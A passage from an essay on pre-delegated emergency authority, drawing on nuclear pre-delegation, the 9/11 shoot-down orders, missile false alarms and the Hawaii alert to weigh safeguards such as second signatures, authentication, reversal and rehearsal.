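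Four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried a nuclear torpedo, and their captains later remembered their orders differently. Some recalled an admiral telling them to fire if an attack holed the hull, while others said only Moscow could approve firing. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges around one of the submarines, the B-59, to make it surface. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, said the exhausted captain ordered the torpedo made ready before Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer, helped calm him down. Other submariners have doubted the story. Whether or not Orlov's account is accurate, the captains had sailed without a shared understanding of when they could fire the torpedo, a problem Eisenhower's briefings were supposed to prevent.

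### Whether advance authority made war less likely

The main argument for pre-delegation is that it removes an enemy's reason to attack the leadership, because killing the president would not prevent retaliation. Feaver and Geers add that signing instructions costs almost nothing, whereas no country could afford communications that would survive every possible attack.

Pre-delegation may also give a president time to think. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, which criticises giving one person sole control, warns that a president facing a reported attack, like "a conductor on a runaway train", may order retaliation for a false alarm. If others can retaliate after the president's death, the president has less need to hurry. Yarynich defended Perimeter for the same reason.

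An enemy can be deterred only by something it knows or suspects. Soviet leaders may have guessed that commanders had this authority, since General Thomas Power, LeMay's successor, told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. But if they believed Johnson's speech in Seattle, Johnson had weakened the deterrent his own instructions were supposed to provide. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends Eisenhower's version, as opposed to pre-delegation in general.

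The political scientist Peter Roman called the policy "Ike's Hair Trigger" and asked why civilian leaders had willingly given up control and "accepted increased dangers". Feaver worries that a commander could abuse the authority. Blair linked pre-delegation to the high state of alert that developed alongside it. If he is right, American presidents got little of the extra time that advance authority was supposed to give them.

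Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) examines what military organisations did under pressure. On 27 October 1962, after an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the alert, they carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which the pilots could physically have fired. Nobody in Washington had intended to leave that choice to a pilot. Sagan's evidence is strongest against the idea that air defence weapons were the safe part of the policy, because junior officers handled them in a hurry.

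No American commander ever used a nuclear weapon under these instructions. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if the chance of a wrongful use had been 8 per cent a year, there would still have been about a 6 per cent chance of none in the 33 years from 1959 to 1992. The record does make a much higher risk unlikely, and it shows that commanders did not exceed their authority during the crises over Berlin and Cuba, when some of them thought war was close. But no attack ever met the conditions, so nobody knows how a commander would have interpreted "major" or "evident intention" with his radar showing an attack and no contact with Washington. The record also can't show that the instructions deterred anyone, because the Soviet leadership may never have planned to attack Washington.

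## Getting the order carried out: 11 September 2001

Eisenhower's commanders never had to use the authority he had given them. On 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney gave a comparably grave order, authorising fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners, but it never reached the air defence pilots circling Washington and New York.

### What the rules already allowed

The United States and Canada jointly run the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which guards the airspace of both countries. In 2001 NORAD had three sets of rules of engagement, the standing orders on when the military may use force and who may approve it. The 9/11 Commission's *Memorandum for the Record*, a partly censored staff paper from the official inquiry into the attacks, summarises these rules.

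Peacetime rules applied at the two lowest alert levels. They let NORAD's commander, General Ralph Eberhart, declare a force hostile and order fighters to engage it. A hostile force could be civilians or terrorists who had committed a hostile act or shown that they intended to. Transition rules applied at higher alert levels and gave emergency authority to officers whose titles are still secret. Wartime rules took effect if Eberhart declared an air defence emergency. A regional or sector commander could also put them into effect locally, at any alert level, by declaring a red warning. The commander of the north-eastern sector, which covered all four hijackings, was a colonel.

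So the authority to shoot down an airliner may already have existed well below the president. The memo tentatively suggested that this depended on how people interpreted the situation. NORAD's plan assumed an attack from abroad but did not exclude one from inside the country. Separate rules from the Joint Chiefs of Staff called for case-by-case decisions on using force inside the United States in peacetime, and said that only the president and the defense secretary could approve rules of engagement.

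Officials also disagreed about whether the military already had the authority to shoot down hijacked planes. President George W. Bush and Cheney both told the Commission that the Defense Department had no such authority before the attacks. General Larry Arnold, who commanded NORAD's region for the continental United States, testified that he would have given the order himself if necessary, "using some emergency authorities". During the attacks, the western sector asked Arnold's headquarters at 10:11 which rules applied, and was told five minutes later that peacetime rules did. Eberhart did not have what the memo calls clear authority until the Pentagon raised the alert level at 10:46, 43 minutes after the last hijacked airliner had crashed.

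Even in an ordinary hijacking, a fighter escort needed approval from the defense secretary's office. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civil air traffic control, had to send its request there through the Pentagon's command centre. The fighters would then follow five miles behind the airliner and watch. *The First 109 Minutes*, an Air Force history (Jones, 2011), describes how this worked in 1993, when a man hijacked a Lufthansa flight and made it fly to New York. The White House at first opposed using the north-eastern sector's fighters and agreed only hours later. It took more than six hours to get fighters behind the airliner, but there was time because the airliner had to refuel and cross the Atlantic.

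In 2001 several people ignored this procedure. Air traffic controllers in Boston called the north-eastern sector directly at 8:37 about American Airlines Flight 11. The sector's commander, Colonel Robert Marr, asked Arnold for permission to launch fighters, and Arnold told him to "scramble the airplanes, and we'd get permission later". The controllers' call came nine minutes before the plane hit the World Trade Center, the longest warning the military had of any of the four hijackings.

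### The morning, minute by minute

The 9/11 Commission's staff reconstructed the morning from tapes, logs and radar data, and presented the results at the Commission's *Twelfth Public Hearing* (2004). The Commission's final report refined some of the times.

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46 | American 11 hits the World Trade Center's North Tower |
| 9:03 | United 175 hits the South Tower |
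| 9:05 | An aide tells Bush, at a school in Florida, that America is under attack |
| 9:35 | Bush's motorcade leaves for the airport |
| 9:37 | Cheney enters the tunnel to the White House shelter; American 77 hits the Pentagon |
| 9:54 | Bush's plane takes off with no fixed destination |
| About 9:58 | Cheney reaches the shelter's conference room |
| Before 10:00 | Bush approves shoot-downs by telephone, according to Cheney |
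| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania after its passengers fight back |
| 10:07 | The air defence sector first hears about the hijacking of United 93 |
| 10:10 | The sector tells its pilots over Washington that they may not shoot |
| 10:10 to 10:15 | Cheney authorises fighters to engage a plane reported 80 miles away |
| 10:12 to 10:18 | Cheney repeats the authorisation, with the plane reported 60 miles away |
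| 10:18 | Cheney calls Bush, who confirms the order |
| About 10:30 | Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reaches the Pentagon's command centre |
| 10:31 | Arnold's headquarters sends the order to the sector |
| 10:39 | Cheney tells Rumsfeld about the order |

The plane Cheney wanted shot down, United 93, had already crashed. The Secret Service was apparently following a display that showed the plane's projected path to Washington rather than its radar position.

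According to his chief of staff, Cheney decided in about the time a batter takes to decide to swing. The order then took 16 to 21 minutes to reach the sector. The Commission estimates that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if it had stayed in the air, so the order would have come too late.

Reporting took even longer. FAA headquarters knew by 9:34 that United 93 had been hijacked, but the sector did not hear of it for another 33 minutes. At about 9:36 controllers in Cleveland asked whether anyone had requested fighters, and offered to call a nearby base themselves. The FAA's national Command Center, in Herndon, Virginia, replied that the decision belonged to people well above them. When the Command Center raised the question with headquarters at 9:49, an official answered that "everybody just left the room". Headquarters never asked for military help with that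 flight. Written authority for Arnold to shoot it down would not have changed much, since he didn't know it was a threat until after it had crashed.

### Whether Bush approved first

The military chain of command runs from the president to the defense secretary and then to the senior commanders, and does not include the vice president. The rules of succession gave Cheney no power either, because Bush was well and in contact, though his line to the shelter kept cutting out. If Bush had already approved the shoot-downs, Cheney was passing on a lawful order. Otherwise, Cheney had no authority to give it, and the fighters would have been acting without valid orders until Bush confirmed it at 10:18.

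Rumsfeld could have avoided the problem, but nobody could find him. He had gone to the crash site, where he helped carry the wounded. The historian Garrett Graff, writing for the website History, quotes a security agent who kept radioing that he was with Rumsfeld, but the communications centre couldn't hear him. Bush reached Rumsfeld briefly soon after 10:00, but they did not discuss shooting down airliners.

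Bush and Cheney gave their account in a joint interview on 29 April 2004. Nobody recorded it, and The Intercept (2022) describes a summary released in November 2022 as the only known official record. Zelikow, the Commission's executive director, wrote that summary, *Commission Meeting with the President and Vice President of the United States* (2004). In it, Cheney says he called Bush from the shelter to ask what the fighters over Washington should do, and that Bush approved shoot-downs before 10:00. Bush remembered discussing how a pilot would feel about getting such an order. He wasn't sure whether he was on his plane, on the steps or on the tarmac at the time, but he insisted that Cheney gave no orders without his permission.

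Two witnesses partly support them. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, remembered Cheney telling Bush that the patrols were up and the pilots would want to know what to do, and then saying "Yes sir". Cheney's military aide believed the two men had spoken but did not hear what they said.

The Commission found no documentary evidence of the call. Cheney's wife and his chief of staff were taking notes nearby, and neither recorded it. Bolten, the deputy White House chief of staff, had heard nothing about an earlier approval, which is why he suggested the call at 10:18. Another White House group, meeting by video, was told at about 10:03 that officials were asking Bush for shoot-down authority, but did not get confirmation until 10:25. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets*, Lee Hamilton, the Commission's vice chairman, said the only evidence was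 the statements of Bush and Cheney, but this overlooks Rice's account.

Cheney's timing is the weakest part of his account. He told the Commission that two logs recorded him in the shelter at 9:44, but he also said that his wife joined him in the tunnel before they walked to the shelter. The Secret Service logged her arrival at the White House at 9:52. If Cheney reached the shelter at 9:58, as the Commission estimated, Bush was already in the air and could not have taken the call on the tarmac.

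Graff thinks Cheney most likely acted alone. The evidence doesn't quite establish this, because the records are incomplete and Rice's conversation could have taken place a few minutes after 10:00, still before Cheney's first authorisation. Either way, Bush confirmed the order within eight minutes. But an official who received it at 10:15 could not have known whether it was valid, and historians still can't tell from the logs. A signed grant of authority would have settled the matter in advance. Cheney told the Commission that it would be better for the president to deal directly with the defense secretary.

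### How the order changed on its way down

The order reached different people with different conditions attached. The Commission's memo and final report show these versions:

| Time | Where it was recorded | When fighters could shoot |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12 | Pentagon command centre | If they could confirm that the plane was hijacked |
| 10:16 | Pentagon command centre | If a plane was heading for Washington without authorisation |
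| 10:31 | NORAD's regional message system | If a suspicious plane did not respond |
| 10:42 | NORAD's regional message system | If a plane did not respond, to save lives on the ground |

An airliner with a broken radio might have met the 10:31 condition, but not the 10:12 one. Whoever relayed the order may have thought they were only shortening it, but the missing words could have led fighter pilots to shoot down a passenger plane they would otherwise have escorted.

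At the sector's headquarters in Rome, New York, staff read the 10:31 message aloud and immediately disagreed about it, because the director of operations was saying no. Marr did not pass it on, and told the Commission he was unaware of its ramifications. The mission commander and the senior weapons director were unsure what the pilots would or should do with it. The pilots' only instructions were to identify each plane by its type and tail number. Nobody had told the pilots from Langley Air Force Base, in Virginia, why they were flying, and their lead pilot suspected a Russian cruise missile when he saw the Pentagon burning.

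Eberhart and Arnold both defended Marr. Eberhart said that commanders feared shooting down the wrong plane as much as missing a hijacked one. Arnold said that NORAD trained its pilots to receive permission to fire only when they needed it, and the fighters had not yet been sent after a particular plane. Commission member Timothy Roemer suggested that warning pilots early about such an unusual order would make mistakes less likely. This was a fair point, since Marr could have told the pilots that Washington had approved shoot-downs in principle but that they must still wait for clearance against a named target.

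His caution did no harm and may have prevented a disaster. All four hijacked planes had crashed before Cheney first gave the order, so any plane the pilots shot down would not have been a hijacked one. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard of another hijacked aircraft five to ten miles away, and Cheney again told the military to "take out" the aircraft, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. That afternoon, officers in Nebraska asked Bush for permission to shoot down a suspicious flight from Madrid. He told them to follow their rules of engagement, and a few minutes later they reported that the plane had landed in Madrid.

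Other fighters had much broader instructions. General David Wherley, who commanded an Air National Guard wing at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, heard that the Secret Service wanted fighters and called to offer some. An agent relayed instructions by telephone from a colleague at the White House, who said they came from Cheney. Wherley was to protect the White House and destroy any aircraft that threatened the Capitol. He interpreted this as "weapons free", which left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot, and gave those orders to the pilots who took off from 10:42 onwards. Two of them, Marc Sasseville and Heather Penney, later said that they had no missiles and expected to have to ram an airliner.

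By 10:45, two groups of fighters were flying over the same city under opposite instructions. The Commission found no evidence that anyone at NORAD's headquarters knew what orders the fighters from Andrews had. Bush was surprised to learn in 2004 that the Secret Service had asked for the Andrews fighters.

The leaders also did not know whether their order had reached the pilots or been carried out. When Cheney briefed Rumsfeld at 10:39, Rumsfeld asked whether it had reached the fighters. Cheney said that it had, and that he understood they had already shot down "a couple of aircraft". Both statements were false. Bush wrote in his 2010 memoir that he, too, had at first thought the order brought down United 93 (Bohn, 2022, *Dramatic new details released of Bush, Cheney dealing with 9/11 attacks*).

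### Grounding every flight

The FAA's order to clear the skies worked far better. After the second crash, controllers in Boston and New York stopped flights in their own regions without waiting for headquarters. At 9:25 the Command Center asked headquarters whether to stop all take-offs nationwide. While executives discussed it, the Command Center gave the order.

The harder decision was what to do with the planes already in the air. At 9:42 television news reported the crash at the Pentagon. Ben Sliney, on his first day as the Command Center's national operations manager, then ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Monte Belger, the FAA's acting deputy head, put the time of the order at 9:45, about seven minutes after the crash. Controllers brought down about 4,500 aircraft, roughly one every two seconds. By 12:16 only military and essential emergency flights were still in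 the air.

Sliney had no written instruction for this situation. He testified that he believed he had the authority because his job was to keep the airspace safe and efficient. Stopping take-offs was a routine measure, though he applied it on a larger scale than usual, and his supervisors and specialists had advised him to order the landings. Belger agreed that Sliney had the authority, and nobody directly criticised Sliney for using it. Cheney credited Norman Mineta, the transportation secretary, with already telling the FAA to ground planes. Belger said that people in Mineta's department had reached the same decision at the same time, but the Command Center did not wait for them.

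Sliney's order was much easier to carry out than Cheney's. Controllers were already talking to the pilots, who knew how to land and had no reason to refuse. Nobody had to work out which planes were hijacked, because the order applied to all of them. A mistake would have stranded passengers and cost the airlines money, but the planes could have taken off again. German judges later forbade the state to shoot down planes with innocent passengers aboard, but it is hard to imagine a court objecting to an early landing.

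The controllers in Boston had also asked the Command Center to warn every cockpit in the country to tighten security. This would have been the easiest order of the morning, and perhaps the most useful. According to questions at the hearing, the request came at 9:16, twelve minutes before the hijackers took over United 93. It went to a manager who was covering Sliney's desk and telephone while he ran the operations floor. Sliney said he never heard about it, and the Commission found no evidence that the Command Center passed the warning on.

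The military had its own power to clear the skies, a Cold War procedure for use against Soviet bombers. Eberhart's staff urged him to invoke it, but he refused to use it unmodified. It would have switched off the radio beacons that airliners needed to land, and made NORAD responsible for thousands of planes that it couldn't keep apart. He waited for a modified version, which he put into effect at about 11:00. It left the beacons on, let the FAA keep control and allowed medical flights. A standing order written for one emergency can be dangerous in another, and Eberhart avoided that danger only because he knew what the procedure would do.

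### Putting the authority in writing

Within about two weeks of the attacks, Bush had approved new rules for shooting down airliners. The New York Times reported on 27 September 2001 that two Air Force generals could now give the order as a last resort, if there was no time to reach the president, Rumsfeld or Eberhart. Arnold held this pre-delegated authority for the 48 contiguous states, and Lieutenant General Norton Schwartz held it for Alaska. The rules, whose full text remains secret, also removed the doubt about whether Arnold had any such power, at least among those who had read them.

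The new authority would have been of little use without earlier warnings. The FAA set up direct lines to NORAD and an open telephone network on which agencies could hear about suspicious flights at once. Eberhart told the Commission in 2004 that, with these changes, he would have at least 17 minutes' warning of a hijacking like American 11, with fighters in position to fire for eight of those minutes. He wanted to use that time to look for a hostile act, such as a steep descent towards a city, because a plane in level flight might be part of an ordinary hijacking, or its passengers might be about to retake it.

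His estimate assumed that the FAA would call immediately. A few weeks before the hearing, almost three years after the attacks, an unidentified aircraft approached New York at 300 knots. Sliney, who had grounded every flight in the country on 11 September, was now managing air traffic around the city. NORAD asked him whether he was requesting military action. He did not know that he could, so he asked NORAD and FAA headquarters over the open network. They first discussed the value of collaboration, then confirmed that he could make the request alone if time was short. By then the plane, which was on a photographic survey, had already passed Manhattan.

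The system did better on 11 May 2005, when a lost pilot flew a small Cessna to within about three miles of the White House. According to officials quoted in the press, Rumsfeld authorised the military to shoot it down if necessary. Fighters dropped flares, and the Cessna turned away. Bush was cycling in Maryland at the time, and his aides told him about it afterwards.

### An order that a stranger can carry out

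In the hospital case, a written grant of authority helps the duty officer only if the engineer at the hosting company knows it exists. The agency should send the company a copy beforehand and agree with it on the exact wording of the order. The order might read: "Disconnect this server from all networks now. Leave it switched on. This order lapses at 7:25 unless the minister confirms it." If the officer just says "take it down", the engineer might wipe the server, along with the evidence of who attacked it.

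The engineer should call back on a number already on file to check that the order is genuine, and then read the order back. This might take two minutes, which is a reasonable delay when a forged order could shut down a hospital's supplier. Only one office should be able to give or change the order. If the police and the health ministry also call with their own versions, the company may end up like the fighters over Washington, with some staff disconnecting servers and others told to leave them alone. The engineer should also report when the server is offline, so that nobody tells the minister this too early.

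The people who will be on duty at night need to rehearse all of this. In 2000, American military planners turned down a proposal to practise for a hijacked airliner flying into the Pentagon, because it did not suit an exercise about Korea. A rehearsal might not have saved the building, but Marr's staff would have had to decide in advance what to tell their pilots.

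## Preventing and reversing mistaken orders

If the duty officer misreads the logs, the engineer at the hosting company could follow every step correctly and still disconnect the wrong server. Some safeguards catch honest mistakes like this before the order goes out, and others limit the damage afterwards.

### Two sources for the trigger

A grant of authority can require evidence from two sources that are unlikely to fail together. The United States designed its missile warning system this way. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars on the ground track the missile. The satellites need this cross-check because they must be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also pick up other sources of heat, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by Senators Hart and Goldwater. Between January 1979 and June 1980, duty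 officers held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless signals or changes to the sensors, and another 147 about possible threats to North America.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the source was test software simulating an attack, which somehow crossed into the live warning display. Newspapers had reported instead that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that nobody could reproduce the exact failure and left open whether a person or a computer had caused it.

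*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), written for President Carter, reports that officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles, but the radars detected none, and the satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The officers checked the display against the sensors and ruled the alarm false in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from when the test data first appeared.

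At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command falsely showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. Staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The display cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Later the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based ones that had supposedly already landed. Officers concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and each command post was seeing a different attack.

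NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they looked normal, and nobody there could see what the computer was sending out. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) says that engineers changed the software after 3 June to catch the error, but this did not prevent a second false alarm on 6 June.

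Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that during one of these alarms an aide told Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when the aide called back to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

Several screens fed by one faulty computer count as a single source. In the hospital case, two analysts agree on the cause, but both have read the same logs. A copy of the destructive code recovered from a hospital's computer would be separate evidence.

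People can also misinterpret an event that independent sources have correctly confirmed. In March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed at first to be heading towards the United States. A second sensor would have confirmed the launch. Two sources would likewise confirm that a program was erasing hospital disks, even if the hospital had ordered old computers erased that night.

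### What a second signature is worth

Suppose an officer wrongly approves 10 per cent of false alarms and recognises 90 per cent of true ones. If two such officers must agree, and their mistakes are independent, they wrongly approve only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent of false alarms. But they both recognise only 0.90 × 0.90 = 81 per cent of true ones. Other rules give different results:

| Rule | False alarms wrongly approved | True alarms acted on |
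|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two officers must agree | 1% | 81% |
| Either of two officers may act | 19% | 99% |
| Two of three officers must agree | 2.8% | 97.2% |

Requiring two of three officers to agree makes both mistaken orders and failures to act less likely than relying on one officer, so it partly avoids the usual trade-off between those errors (the always/never dilemma). But it requires three competent people to be awake, even in the middle of the night, and to have time to look at the evidence.

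The value of a second signature depends on what each kind of error costs. In the earlier example of an AI model attacking other systems, one alarm in 20 was true. Over 1,000 alarms, a second signature would prevent about 86 mistaken suspensions but miss four or five more real attacks, or about 19 mistakes prevented for each additional attack missed. A missed attack that ran all day would cost $240 million, and a mistaken suspension would cost $2 million an hour. The second signature would therefore be worth requiring only if mistaken suspensions lasted more than about six hours. If every refused alarm went on to the leader, a miss would cost much less, and the threshold would fall to about an hour and a quarter. A government that can reliably reverse a mistake within minutes may do better to let one officer act.

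These figures assume that the officers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they rely on the same data. On 3 June 1980, for example, a second officer at Strategic Air Command would have seen the same false missile warning. Suppose that in 5 per cent of false alarms the display is so convincing that any officer would approve the order. Each officer still wrongly approves 10 per cent overall, but two officers together approve about 5.3 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Adding more officers can't bring the figure below 5 per cent.

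Deference to rank has a similar effect, since a junior officer may sign only because a superior already has. It helps if the second officer works from different evidence and gives an opinion before hearing the first officer's. Hart and Goldwater recommended something similar for nuclear war, with one command judging whether an attack was under way and another responding. Everyone they asked agreed, though they admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question.

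A second signature works best when one person has misunderstood what their colleagues understood. One such misunderstanding occurred in Hawaii on 13 January 2018, during a missile drill at the state's emergency management agency. A supervisor pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command played a recording over the telephone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the words "this is not a drill", which did not belong in the script.

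According to *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), a presentation to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), an officer sent phones across the state a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile during a drill. The officer later claimed to have heard only "this is not a drill". The officer picked the live alert from a menu that also listed test alerts, then clicked "yes" when the software asked for confirmation in the same words it used for a test. Nobody else had to approve the alert. Wiley could not judge whether the officer's account was true, because the officer refused an interview. However, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error* notes that the commission's final report accepted that the officer had believed the threat was real. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) told senators that requiring a second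 officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since everyone else knew it was a drill.

### Proving that an order is genuine

The drill in Hawaii also exposed a weakness in authentication, the process of proving who sent a message. A supervisor could imitate Pacific Command with a telephone and a recording. If real warnings had required a code that only Pacific Command held, the officer would have noticed it was missing.

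Forgery has since become much easier. The FBI (2025) warned in May 2025 that impostors had since April been sending texts and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials. Many of the targets were current or former officials. In June someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing style in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. In December the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced such activity back to 2023 and listed White House officials, cabinet members and members of Congress among those impersonated.

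These impostors mostly wanted information, money or access to accounts, but an attacker could use the same methods to forge an emergency order. The FBI advises people not to assume that a message from a senior official is authentic. That advice is sensible, but it also gives the engineer at the hosting company a good reason to refuse a real order at 3:25 a.m.

Calling back on a number already on file protects against an imitated voice, but it doesn't work if the telephones are down or the attacker controls them. A digital signature is stronger. The officer signs the written order with a small device that holds the agency's secret key, and the company has a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. The company's software can confirm within seconds that the order came from that device and that nobody has altered it. A serial number on each order prevents an attacker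 from reusing an old one. If the grant requires two officers, the software can refuse any order that lacks two signatures.

The agency and the company also need a method that works without the internet. They could each keep a sealed copy of a code list, and the officer would read out the next unused code by telephone or radio. Both sides should agree beforehand that no emergency excuses a missing code, because an impostor is likely to claim there is no time for one.

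Digital signatures and the coded locks on nuclear weapons both stop outsiders, but neither stops someone who holds the key or code. An officer can therefore put a valid signature on a mistaken order.

### Starting with the mildest measure

On 3 June 1980 Strategic Air Command took less than two minutes to send its bomber crews to their aircraft and have them start the engines, but it did not let any bomber move. When the display cleared, the crews switched the engines off and stayed on board. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape, and sending them to attack would have required many more decisions by senior leaders.

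When a faulty computer caused the two June alarms within four days, the duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of an attack. Afterward, the officer usually had to compare NORAD's data with the sensor data first. Even a mild measure such as alerting crews needs some evidence behind it.

Mild measures can also set off stronger ones. On 3 June the Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior commanders, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The call automatically started preparations to launch Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD confirmed that nothing was coming. In November 1979, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft also took off, without the president on board.

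An opponent may see such preparations and respond. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter after the November alarm that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June 1980 journalists asked whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, and a US defence official would not rule it out. Brown told Carter that human judgement would prevent any irreversible step. The National Security Archive contrasts this with the view of Scott Sagan, who argued that officers might have gone further if a false alarm had coincided with a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Sagan's objection is persuasive, because in either case the officers would have had much more reason to believe the alarm.

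In the hospital case, the officer could first tell the company to block the harmful update and leave the rest of the server running. If the code kept spreading, the officer could then order the company to disconnect the whole server. But the milder measure has to be strong enough to stop the harm. If the attacker can rename the file, blocking it wastes several minutes while another hospital loses its records. The grant should therefore let the officer skip a step, provided they record why.

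### Ending a mistaken order

A review helps only if people act on its result. On 6 June 1980 NORAD said almost at once that it had no confidence in the displays, but Strategic Air Command kept its crews on alert until 17 minutes after the first false signal. A grant of authority can avoid this delay by stating that the order ends as soon as the reviewer finds the alarm was false.

The minister in the hospital case has four hours to confirm the order, but the company's engineers will have examined the server within thirty minutes. An agency colleague who took no part in the decision could then use their findings to check the order. The officer who gave the order is a poor choice of reviewer, since cancelling it means admitting a mistake.

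In Hawaii the agency realised its mistake almost immediately but took 38 minutes to correct it:

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the missile alert |
| 8:08 | The alert sounds on the officer's own phone |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert |
| 8:20 | The agency says on Facebook and Twitter that there is no threat |
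| 8:26 | The agency calls FEMA, which runs the national alert system, and gets no answer |
| 8:30 | A second call gets through |
| 8:31 | An official starts preparing a correction |
| 8:45 | The correction goes out to phones, radio and television |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped the system from sending the alert to more phones, but it did not withdraw the messages people had already received or tell anyone they were safe. The state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), found that a colleague told the officer who sent the alert to cancel it. The officer did nothing, so another employee took over the mouse and canceled the alert.

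Wiley reported that the agency had never considered that it might send a false alert, so it had no procedure for correcting one. Calls from the public jammed its telephone lines. The governor could not post a correction on Twitter until 8:24 because he did not know his password.

Oliveira also blamed a mistaken belief that the agency had to consult FEMA. But *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, reports that staff said they knew they could act alone but wanted advice because the original alert had been so serious. Either way, contacting FEMA took only about five minutes. The agency lost far more time before it first called FEMA, and another 14 minutes preparing and sending a correction. If it had written one in advance and made one person responsible for sending it, the false alarm might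 have lasted five minutes.

The agency wrote a standard correction after the incident and began requiring two officers to validate every alert. The second check probably slows corrections too, but a false all-clear during a real attack would bring people out of their shelters.

Other authorities had also neglected reversal. FEMA recommended, but did not require, that alert software be able to cancel a message. The FCC's rules on what states' emergency alert plans must contain did not specify procedures for preventing or correcting false alerts.

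In the hospital case, the grant should name the position that can cancel the order, and a substitute for when that person is asleep. The agency should write the cancellation at the same time as the order. McGinnis recommended sending corrections through the same systems as the original alert, so that they reach the same people. If the officer has sent the order to two hosting companies, both need the cancellation. The companies should authenticate it as carefully as the order, because the attacker wants the server reconnected.

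### What rehearsals reveal

Hawaii's agency had practised its missile checklist 26 times before the false alert. In December 2017 it also ran three exercises to federal standards, with a formal review afterwards. The checklist had 20 steps, but the drill on 13 January was due to stop after step 7. Steps 18 to 20 covered ending an alert, and none of them told staff how to send an all-clear. The agency's planners had noticed this gap, but the formal review did not recommend filling it. An exercise is unlikely to reveal a missing step if it ends before anyone needs that step.

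Exercises can also cause the accidents they are meant to prevent, as the Hawaii drill did. Hawaii's officers sent tests and live alerts from the same screen with the same login, while most other agencies kept the two apart. Test data also caused the false alarm of November 1979. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but had not received the money. After the alarm it got a separate test site at a cost of $16 million, according to the GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

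The Hawaii supervisor had also chosen to make the drill harder by running it without warning during a shift change. The incoming supervisor thought the drill was only for the night staff and was not in the room to supervise. Surprise makes a drill more realistic, but someone in charge still has to know who is taking part.

Governments have begun to rehearse AI emergencies. In June 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held the first federal exercise with private companies on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from government and industry met in Reston, Virginia, and talked through their response to a simulated attack. That exercise and a second one in September helped the agency write a January 2025 guide on how companies and government can voluntarily share information about such incidents. A discussion like this can show that nobody knows whom to call,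 but not how long a tired engineer needs to check a signature or whether the engineer will obey the order.

In the hospital case, the night staff could rehearse on a server that no customer uses, with some false alarms and forged orders. A few exercises would probably expose a missing telephone number or an expired key. They couldn't show that mistakes are rare, because the agency would need about 300 false alarms in a row without a wrongful order to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below 1 per cent. Each exercise should continue until someone has cancelled the order and the server is back online.

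## Preventing abuse of a standing power

Safeguards against honest mistakes may fail to stop deliberate abuse. Officers usually want their honest mistakes caught, but an officer who abuses a power knows the order is improper and will try to make it look proper. The signature on the order will be genuine, and a second officer may share the first one's motives.

Suppose the duty officer in the hospital case holds written authority to disconnect servers that are spreading destructive code. The officer could use that authority for another purpose, such as taking down a site that has published a leaked exam paper. The officer could also target a newspaper that has embarrassed the minister by claiming that its website carries malicious code. Or the agency could keep renewing a justified order long after engineers have cleaned the server.

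### What each check costs in speed

| Check | How it limits abuse | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | Rules out other purposes | Minutes to check each condition, and no authority at all in an emergency the drafters did not foresee |
| Confirmation deadline | A senior official must defend the order | None before the order |
| Automatic expiry | Ends an order that has outlasted the emergency | None at the start, but a long emergency needs new orders |
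| Published reasons | Lets the target and the press challenge a pretext | A few minutes of writing |
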